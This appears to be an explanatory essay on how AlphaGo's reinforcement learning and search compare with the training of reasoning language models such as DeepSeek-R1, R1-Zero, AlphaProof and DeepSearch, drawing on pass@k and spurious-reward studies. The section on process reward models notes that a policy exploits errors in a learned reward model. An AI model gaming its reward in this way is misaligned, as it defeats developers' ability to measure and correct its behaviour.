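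Imitation provides far more information. Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample* notes that seeing a correct token to which the model gave probability $p$ conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits, or 6.6 bits at 1%. The post also claims that reinforcement learning conveys more than imitation once the pass rate is above 50%. A reader's comment on Dwarkesh Podcast corrects this claim, which compares an average over passes and failures with the information from one particular token. Learning the right answer always conveys at least as much as learning whether a guess was right. For example, if a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, learning which is correct conveys 1.49 bits on average, while learning only whether the first is correct conveys 1 bit.

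The gap widens as answers get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a model learning tasks at the edge of its ability might generate over a million tokens per attempt, and so receive less than one bit of information per million tokens. The length is a guess based on how many tokens OpenAI's o3 used in tests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that generating those tokens takes much more computation than processing the same number in pretraining.

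Go has the same limit. Self-play keeps the information per game close to its maximum because the opponent is about as strong as the policy, but the results of all AlphaGo's self-play games still held at most 160 kilobytes of information. That was enough because the policy already played well after imitation and only needed correcting.

The few bits from reinforcement learning may also be worth more than the many from text. The Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of a sentence that states Bob's favourite colour. A model can't know the colour in advance, so the sentence is informative in the technical sense, but learning it helps with almost nothing else. A test result, by contrast, is direct evidence of whether the model can do the task.

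A value function learns from the same passes and failures, so it has the same limit, but it can combine results from many episodes and apply them to individual tokens. AlphaGo's successor went further by using tree search to produce a training target for every move.

### How much of the machinery was needed

Language models did not need all the methods of game reinforcement learning to train on short answers. Because developers expected that they would, they trained a value network they could have done without and kept a setting of $\lambda$ that suited robots and video games. AlphaGo didn't need all of these methods either, since its policy improved through plain REINFORCE and gained only slightly from a value function during training.

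The expectation is more accurate for long chains of reasoning, where crediting every token equally wastes more of the information in each result. The ByteDance experiments suggest that a well-trained value function can help there, although GRPO trained R1 without one. The bandit description is inaccurate once a model runs code or uses other tools partway through an episode, because the model then receives output from outside itself.

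## Searching over text: DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt to follow AlphaGo

Grading a long answer only as pass or fail gives almost no information about any one step in it. AlphaGo's successors got around this with tree search, which gave them a separate training target for every move. DeepSeek tried to do the same for language while developing R1, but gave up. Its short account of the attempt gives reasons but no measurements. Other researchers have made search work on text in narrower settings, and their results help show which of those reasons matter most.

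### What search did for AlphaGo

With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, Go has roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, lines of play. AlphaGo's policy reduces the breadth of the search by pointing it to a few likely moves, and the value network reduces the depth by judging a position without playing it out. As a formula, the search's rule for choosing a move $a$ in position $s$ is to take the one with the highest value of

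$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier passes through the move, and $P$ is the probability the policy gives it. $N(s)$ counts visits to the position, and $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the move. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose the policy gives the usual move a probability of 50% and a surprising one 1%. At first the usual move's bonus is 50 times the surprising move's. After 99 visits to the usual move and none to the surprising one, the surprising move's bonus is twice the usual move's, so the search will soon try it unless the usual move is doing clearly better.

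On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Silver and colleagues found that a version that weighted the value network's predictions and quick playouts equally when scoring positions won at least 95% of games against versions with other settings. Playout moves are weak, but the rules of Go score the final position exactly, so the search had some evidence that did not depend on the value network.

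AlphaGo's imitation policy suggested better moves for the search than its stronger self-play policy did, but a value network trained on the self-play policy's games judged positions better than one trained on the imitation policy's games. Reinforcement learning had narrowed the self-play policy's choices. It narrows language models in a similar way, as the collapse of entropy in the *DAPO* runs showed, so the model that gives the best answers on its own may not suggest the best steps for a search.

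### A training target for every move

The AlphaGo of 2016 searched only when it played. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor of 2017, also learned from its searches. It ran one at every position of a self-play game and trained its network to predict both the winner and how the search had divided its visits among the moves. Leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one position is

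$$L = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,\log p(a\mid s)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ the network's prediction of it, and $p$ the policy. Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a search of 800 passes visits them 120, 640 and 40 times. The training target is then 15%, 80% and 5%, so the policy learns to prefer the second move whether or not it goes on to win this game. This is imitation learning with the search in the place of the human expert.

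In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang contrasts search with learning from wins alone. He imagines about 100 games of 300 moves each, in which only one move across all the games is better than the policy's usual play. Copying the other 30,000 or so moves would only reproduce the existing policy. Search improves on the policy's choice at each position, so there is no need to work out which move won the game.

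The targets are better only if the search plays better than the policy it started from. That depends on the value network, which the same loop is training. In Go, the process can start from poor predictions because every game ends in a true result, which corrects them. AlphaZero repeated the method in chess and shogi, where games also end in a true result.

### What DeepSeek tried

DeepSeek wanted a way to spend more computation on a question and get a better answer. According to the section on unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1*, its researchers took AlphaGo and AlphaZero as their models and proceeded as follows:

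- They prompted the language model to put tags in its answers, each marking off a step of reasoning, so that a search could branch between steps instead of between tokens.
- They ran Monte Carlo tree search on a collection of questions, with a value model they had trained beforehand to guide it from step to step.
- They trained both the language model and the value model on the questions and the answers the search had found.
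- They repeated the search with the two improved models, intending each round to produce better answers for the next.

This is AlphaGo Zero's loop with reasoning steps in place of moves. DeepSeek gives two reasons why it did not scale up. One is that the search space grows far faster with text than in a board game. To keep the search manageable, the researchers limited how far it could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, a line of reasoning that looks better than its close alternatives but is not the best available.

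The other reason is that it is hard to train a value model to judge fine-grained steps. The value model guides every step of the search, so its mistakes directly affect the answers. The search can't find better answers until the value model improves, and the value model needs better answers to learn from. DeepSeek notes that AlphaGo's success depended on a value model that kept improving, and says it could not reproduce this improvement with text.

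Search guided by a value model trained beforehand could still improve answers at inference, but the model did not keep improving from round to round. The paper warns that these setbacks don't prove the methods can't work, and it doesn't report the size of the models, the number of rounds or the cap. DeepSeek made the attempt early in the project, when its researchers were also finding that models of 7 and 16 billion parameters gained little from any reinforcement learning on competition problems. If they tried search on models of that size, the small size may have contributed to the failure.

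#### Process reward models

DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models, which score each step of an answer without needing a search tree. The paper lists three limitations. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, once a learned model supplies the reward, the policy will exploit its errors, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

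Because of the last of these limitations, DeepSeek used no learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, whether they judged steps or whole answers. It did find process reward models useful for picking the best of several finished answers and for guiding a search, but the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

Search can make a flawed score more harmful because it favors continuations with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. If all the continuations are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 16 will be overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2. AlphaGo's search carried the same risk, but playouts and finished games kept correcting its scores.

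### Does the number of possible texts matter?

The number of possible texts is a weak argument against searching over them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with $10^{360}$ lines of play in Go, but nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and a pretrained model gives them negligible probability. If a model chose, on average, between two equally likely tokens, it would have about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, likely answers of that length, which is fewer than the lines of play in Go.

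The same discount applies to Go, because AlphaGo's policy also rules out most moves. With three plausible moves per turn, Go has about $10^{72}$ plausible lines of play. The space of text is probably still larger, especially when an answer runs to many thousands of tokens. But no program could list even $10^{72}$ possibilities, and AlphaGo played at a professional level by examining a tiny sample. A search needs good candidates and a way to recognize the best of them, and neither depends directly on the total number of possibilities.

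The cap on expansions is more serious. In Go, the search starts with a list of every legal move, and the bonus for unvisited moves can eventually lead it to try any of them. In text, the search can only visit continuations that the model happened to write. If the useful next step has a 5% chance of appearing in each continuation and the cap allows eight, the search will miss that step about two times in three.

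Even so, a search with this cap could be very effective. If a solution needs three such steps in a row, a single answer gets all three right once in 8,000 tries. A search that always chose the useful step when it appeared would succeed about once in 26 tries, while one that picked among the eight options at random would do no better than the single answer. Most of the benefit therefore depends on judging unfinished answers well, which makes the value model the more important of DeepSeek's two difficulties.

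### Three ways in which text differs from a board

Go's rules define what counts as a move, but the designers of a search over text have to decide what counts as a step. If each step is a single token, most branches differ only in trivial wording. If each step is half a solution, the search can do little more than sample several answers and keep the best. DeepSeek let the model mark the steps with tags, but nothing guarantees that a tag falls where a real decision is made.

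Different words can also express the same step. Two orders of play in Go often lead to the same position, and a program can merge them. "So x is 3" and "hence x = 3" are different texts, even though they express the same mathematics. The formula for choosing moves relies on visit counts, and Jang points out that a language model will probably never sample the same step twice. If 16 samples express three ideas in 16 wordings, the search records 16 moves with one visit each, and the counts don't show which idea it has explored least. A program can fix a small set of sampled steps and return to those as if they were the legal moves. This makes the counts useful again, but the search may still use much of its computation on duplicates.

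The hardest problem is judging an argument before it is finished. In Go, a lost position stays lost against a perfect opponent, however well the player continues. But a model writing an answer can reject everything it has written so far and start again. With enough room left, a perfect mathematician could recover from any beginning, so under perfect play every unfinished answer would have the same value. Unfinished answers differ in value only because real models often fail to notice or fix their mistakes. A value model for text therefore has to predict how well a particular policy will recover, and its predictions go out of date as training makes the policy better at recovering.

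This value is still well defined, as the chance that the current policy will finish with a correct answer. One can estimate it by letting the policy finish many times, but that takes a lot of computation. If the chance is near 50%, getting an estimate to within about five percentage points takes 100 completions, each perhaps thousands of tokens long. AlphaGo's quick playout policy needed 2 microseconds per move, so it could finish a 150-move game in 0.3 milliseconds. Its value network was nearly as accurate as playouts by the self-play policy and used a 15,000th of the computation. There is no equally fast way to finish an argument in language, and the experiments at ByteDance showed that training a network to predict the outcome instead takes a lot of care.

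### Where search over text has worked

Several systems have avoided some of these problems, and they differ most in how they judge unfinished work:

| System | One step | How the search judges unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A move | Value network and quick playouts |
| Board-game language model | A move, written as text | Win probabilities learned from game engines |
| AlphaProof | A step in a formal proof | A trained network, in a language that checks every step |
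| DeepSearch | A passage of reasoning | Results of finished branches whose answers a program has checked |
| DeepSeek's attempt | A tagged passage of reasoning | Value model retrained on what the search found |

#### Board games in text

Language-model networks themselves are not the obstacle. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the kind used in Google's Gemini models on games written out as text. The 2.7-billion-parameter model reads a position, lists the legal moves and predicts the chance of winning with each. It also works out the position that follows a move, so the search doesn't need a chess program to apply the rules.

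Without search, the model reached an estimated chess rating of 2,923. Tree search with 100 simulations per move raised this to 2,988, and 2,000 simulations raised it to 3,209. The ratings with search overstate its strength because they are anchored to ratings for fast games, in which the model would not have time to search that much. Its play improved steadily with the number of simulations, as AlphaGo's did.

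However, the model learned to value positions from game engines. For chess, the engine was Stockfish, which can analyse any position and supply an accurate label for training. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on such engines and on large collections of games, and they call the design of good value functions for general conversation an open question. Their experiment therefore leaves out the harder part of the problem, learning to judge without an expert to copy, which is where DeepSeek failed.

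#### AlphaProof and formal mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did learn in a loop like AlphaZero's, but it writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every line. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* explains that a network evaluating possible next moves guides a Monte Carlo tree search, as in the game programs.

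Lean removes much of what makes ordinary text hard to search. Each step is a command that Lean either accepts or rejects, and after each accepted command Lean displays exactly what remains to be proved. Two commands that leave the same goals can be treated as leading to the same position. AlphaProof still has to learn which valid steps are helpful, because Lean checks only whether they are valid. But an accepted step can't later prove to be wrong, and a finished proof is certainly correct. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) contrasts this with models that reason in informal language, whose arguments are difficult to verify.

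AlphaProof also needed far more problems than mathematicians had written in Lean. As described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), it trained on statements that software had translated into Lean, about 80 million of them according to Nature Asia. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, a separate program for geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, earning 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The AlphaGo recipe worked here mostly unchanged, though only on problems that someone can state in Lean.

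#### DeepSearch

Language models do most of their mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, with only the final answer checked. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used tree search to train a model in that setting. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it was barely improving with more. To save computation, *DeepSearch* searched only on problems the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts.

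At each point in the tree, the model writes several possible next steps, and the search extends some of them until branches reach an answer or a length limit. A program checks the answers. The search then passes each result back up its branch, giving more weight to later steps, so that each step gets its own score. If no branch is correct, the search passes back the model's most confident wrong answer, because training against confident mistakes helped more than training against random ones. The search doesn't use a value network, which avoids DeepSeek's main difficulty but requires running many branches to the end.

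Wu and colleagues also replaced AlphaGo's way of choosing where to search next. Their program compares all the unexpanded ends of the tree at once, rather than starting from the question and picking one branch at each fork. It scores each end mainly by how well the preceding step has done, with a small bonus for depth. On 1,200 very hard problems, this change reduced the number of search rounds by about 10% and led to better answers.

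They added the parts of the method one at a time and measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.70% |
| With plain tree search | 60.27% |
| With a new scoring rule, using the final result for every step | 61.38% |
| With a separate score for each step | 61.85% |
| With scores measured against the tree's average result | 62.32% |
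| With the new rule for where to search next | 62.95% |

Plain tree search made the model worse, which agrees with DeepSeek's experience. Wu and colleagues credit the new search rule with the largest single gain, but in their figures the rule added 0.63 points and the first change to the scoring added 1.11. Giving each step its own score, the closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's target for every move, added about half a point.

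The full method took 330 processor-hours. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for 1,883 hours brought the same starting model only to 62.02%. So search improved the model more than further ordinary training did, using ordinary text whose intermediate steps nobody had checked. But the total gain was 1.25 points, on one small model and one subject. This is evidence that search can help a model past a plateau, and much weaker evidence that it could take a model from ordinary to expert ability, as it did in Go.

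### Long reasoning as a substitute

R1 does some of its searching within a single answer, where it tries an approach, checks it, and often goes back to try another. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which usually answers without such reasoning, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers hardly helped, although 16 of its answers contain more tokens than one of R1's.

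*DeepSeek-R1* attributes this difference to the fact that separate samples can't build on one another. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect. A failed attempt in a long text remains available to the model and may show why the approach failed, whereas the branches of an AlphaGo search share only averages and visit counts. Writing the search out also means there is no need to define steps or maintain a separate value model, since the same network proposes and judges ideas.

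Schultz and colleagues trained a version of their chess model to do this deliberately. They turned search trees into text, and the model learned to write out a tree before choosing its move. It played better when allowed a larger tree. In one position its first choice was wrong, but it found the only winning move after writing out the lines that followed. R1, by contrast, had no search trees to copy, and nobody told it when to backtrack.

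*Reasoning is not search*, an online essay by a chess player, raises a broader objection to copying AlphaGo. The player goes through a winning combination and finds very little tree search in it. Instead, the player mostly looked for constraints, such as a defence that the next move had to prevent, until only one move remained. A reader replied that a search with a good ordering of moves would also examine very few. The exchange doesn't settle how people think, but it suggests an advantage of written reasoning. A language model can state a constraint specific to the problem and use it to rule out many options together, whereas AlphaGo's search has to lower its estimate of each move separately.

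Written reasoning has weaknesses that tree search would not. Nothing makes the model return to an idea it has neglected, and R1 sometimes follows a wrong argument to the end. It solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, but 90% at least once in 64 attempts. DeepSeek therefore suggests that voting or tree search could complement long reasoning. Long reasoning improves the answer, as search improved AlphaGo's moves in play, but it doesn't replace the other use of search in games, which is to provide a better target for each step in training. R1 still learned from GRPO, which gives every token of an answer the same credit.

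AlphaGo's search was a poor guide for training R1. It led DeepSeek to depend on a value model that was meant to improve through its own searches, but in text even a correct judgment of an unfinished answer changes with the policy. The wider idea that search can teach a model more than its own unaided attempts was sound. It held in Lean, where software checks each step, and to a small extent in DeepSearch, where only the final answers were checked. Jang considers the question still open for language models in general and expects researchers to return to some form of looking ahead. He thinks it suits mathematics better than business negotiation, where it is much harder to back up and compare alternatives.

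## Learning without demonstrations: AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches, without human games. DeepMind gave it only the rules of Go, so it began by playing at random. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that after three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

That score doesn't show how much dropping the human games helped. AlphaGo Zero also used one network in place of separate policy and value networks, and its training targets came from search. DeepMind's paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), therefore compares it with a network of the same design that learned to predict moves in human games. The human-trained network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better within a day.

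Even this comparison is only between self-play and imitation alone. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master with nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but started it on human games, so it is a closer test of whether such a start does lasting harm. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also kept some hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not explain the whole gap.

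The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than ones that rely on human expertise. The usual lesson is that human data speeds up early training but limits final performance.

It is unusually easy to start learning Go without demonstrations, because every game of self-play has a winner. Even two random players produce one success per game for training to reinforce. By contrast, if a correct reply needs ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a language model with random weights will produce it about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Some games are also too hard to learn this way, as AlphaStar's tests without human data showed.

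### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without SFT

DeepSeek tried a version of the idea on language with R1-Zero, the model it built before R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's researchers suspected that human demonstrations would limit a reasoning model. Written solutions often omit the checking and reconsidering that led to them, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn those steps. DeepSeek therefore skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

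The prompt contained instructions for the model to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. The reward had two equally weighted components, a verifiable reward for a correct answer and a reward for using the tags, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

Automatic checks on answers are less exact than the rules of Go. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject roughly 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation or formatting. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than random errors of this size, which mostly slow learning down.

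R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, a total of about 5.3 million. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's, and reached 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek highlights an "aha moment" in which the model interrupts its algebra and starts to re-evaluate the problem.

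Part of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and actual answer length jumped.

#### Why R1 brought demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions because its training covered only reasoning tasks. For R1, DeepSeek brought back an initial round of SFT on a few thousand demonstrations, mainly to make the product more pleasant to use.

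R1-Zero itself produced most of the reasoning in the demonstrations, and people mainly changed the style. DeepSeek sampled several of its solutions to each problem and kept the ones that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results.

R1 then went through reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT on broader data, and more reinforcement learning:

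| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad problems (CNMO 2024) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the first SFT | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| R1 after the second SFT | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

R1 started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the second row shows the effect of a few thousand demonstrations on a model that had scored 15.6% on AIME. The demonstrations produced about 70% of R1-Zero's gain, which agrees with the first half of the lesson from Go, that demonstrations speed up the start. But they could do so only because R1-Zero had already found solutions worth copying.

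The olympiad column gives some support to the second half, since the finished R1 still scores nine points lower than R1-Zero. But the demonstrations may not be the cause. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which slightly lowered its performance, and trained it on many tasks besides reasoning.

### What R1-Zero had already learned

R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning, but it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. AlphaGo Zero had seen no human play. R1-Zero is therefore more like the 2016 AlphaGo, whose training also began with imitation.

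DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model contributed a lot. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, which exposed it to many examples of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which it may have learned from indirectly. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

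A model can start over after a mistake even before reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model. An AIME question asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items it lists. The model first gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible, and starts over. It then runs into a contradiction, changes its approach and reaches the correct answer, 73. The researchers picked this answer from 2,048 attempts, so it shows that the model can correct itself but gives little evidence of how often it does.

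### How a model can improve at one attempt and get worse at 256

R1-Zero's score could have risen because reinforcement learning taught it to solve new kinds of problem, or because it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

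$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 2\%$, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include a correct one about 99% of the time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training makes it much better at one of them and hopeless at the other:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
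| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, yet it can solve fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection:

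| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised scores almost equally on the training problems and on new ones, and lowered pass@256 only slightly. After that, the model gained another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and its pass@256 fell faster. Much of the narrowing therefore came from continuing to train after the model had stopped learning much that carried over to new problems.

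Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems. Its base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems. Programs are much harder to guess, and the programming results showed the same pattern.

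Imitation had the opposite effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1. This model beat its base however many attempts the two were given. In these tests, then, demonstrations from a stronger model added abilities, while reinforcement learning mostly did not. This is the reverse of what happened in Go, where there was no stronger player to copy.

Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible texts, which is too large to explore from scratch. Training therefore relies on the pretrained model to suggest answers. Answers far from its usual output are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so the policy stays close to what it already knew. AlphaGo Zero could use search to find moves that its policy alone was unlikely to choose, but GRPO has no search.

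### The case that reinforcement learning adds abilities

The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, tested whether longer training on more varied tasks, with resets of the reference policy, would do better. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* reports that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) says these gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles that arrange letters in two dimensions.

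*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that each side could be right about a different stage of training. Early training reinforces answers that already succeed and may narrow the model's range, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it.

Another objection is that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that training usually samples only about eight answers per problem. If just one is correct, the estimated success rate is one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the policy less varied and less likely to solve other problems.

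Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a Qwen model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. These updates have no correct answers to reinforce, so they can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

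Some of the newly solvable problems may have been solvable before training, though. A problem that the base model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256, and it would then be wrongly counted as impossible for the base model.

Artificial tasks give researchers more control over what the base model knows. *RL Grokking Recipe* used puzzle families designed to require strategies unlike those in the model's earlier training, and training in stages brought the model to a 100% success rate on one family. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the base model had the component skills but had never seen them combined, and reinforcement learning taught it combinations that transferred to other tasks. AlphaGo's self-play also worked by combining familiar moves.

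*Primitives and Paths* concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Applying reinforcement learning to a checkpoint from partway through pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it.

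The evidence also looks better for reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent whose best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a weak test, because Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained models.

### Finishing on time and getting it right more often

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, provides the broadest check so far on released models. The study compares 20 models trained by reinforcement learning, including a later version of ProRL, with the reasoning models they started from. It divides each change in accuracy into three parts:

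- **Finishing** is the change from completing an answer before reaching the token limit more or less often.
- **Reliability** is the change from being right more or less often when the answer is complete.
- **Reach** is what the trained model gains on problems that its base completed eight times and got wrong every time. Yang subtracts the same quantity with the two models swapped, which allows for luck.

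When the token limit was tight, most of the trained models' improvement came from finishing their answers within it. Yang picked problems on which the trained models did better than their base models with a limit of 4,000 tokens, solving 68% compared with 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models solved 80%, so they could already solve most of these problems but had often run out of tokens. The ProRL model's entire gain on physics problems also came from finishing more answers, when tested at the token limit used in its training.

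In 16 of the 20 pairs, the base model nearly always finished within the training limit. Reliability on physics problems rose in all 16, by about 3 percentage points on average. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these results held up after resampling or a closer reading.

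Yang's study is a preprint by one researcher. It tests only physics and mathematics, so it doesn't rule out the gains that *ProRL* found on letter puzzles. All 20 starting models had already learned from long reasoning traces, unlike R1-Zero's starting model. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer training of this kind regularly enables models to solve problems in new areas of mathematics.

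*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, found that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. The test was small, and the report acknowledges that the team did not try ProRL's recipe.

### Learning from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, even a poor reward might be enough to improve its performance. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced nearly three quarters of that gain.

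Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping in GRPO. Suppose the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2 and a token has a probability of 90%. The upper limit would be 108%, which the probability can't reach, so clipping never stops an increase. But it stops decreases once the probability falls to 72%. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes, so likely tokens tend to become more likely.

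This helps if the model's likely behaviour happens to be good. Qwen's mathematical models often reason by writing out code, although they can't run it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. AlphaGo Zero could not have benefited this way because it had no good behaviour to strengthen at the start.

Shao and colleagues found that such rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen. It describes an OLMo 2 model trained with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. A Llama model showed the same pattern.

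*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve memorized answers to test problems instead of reasoning. If so, part of the improvement on MATH-500 comes from recall rather than better mathematical ability.

Correct rewards still matter in other setups. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a Qwen model with PPO and reversed the rewards for some of the questions. The model reached 76% on MATH-500 when they reversed none and 72% when they reversed 40%. When they reversed half, which removes all information about correctness, the model learned nothing. Results with random rewards therefore show that a large gain on a benchmark can come from existing habits, but not that all gains do.

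### Is human data the limit or the foundation?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, take AlphaGo Zero as a guide to the future. Their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience* argues that learning from human data can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They expect the largest advances to come from agents that learn mainly by acting in the world and observing what happens. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on this view.

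Karpathy draws nearly the opposite lesson from games. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called OpenAI's early work on games a misstep. He had worked there on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but they started with so little knowledge that they almost never earned a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and he thinks pretraining had to come first.

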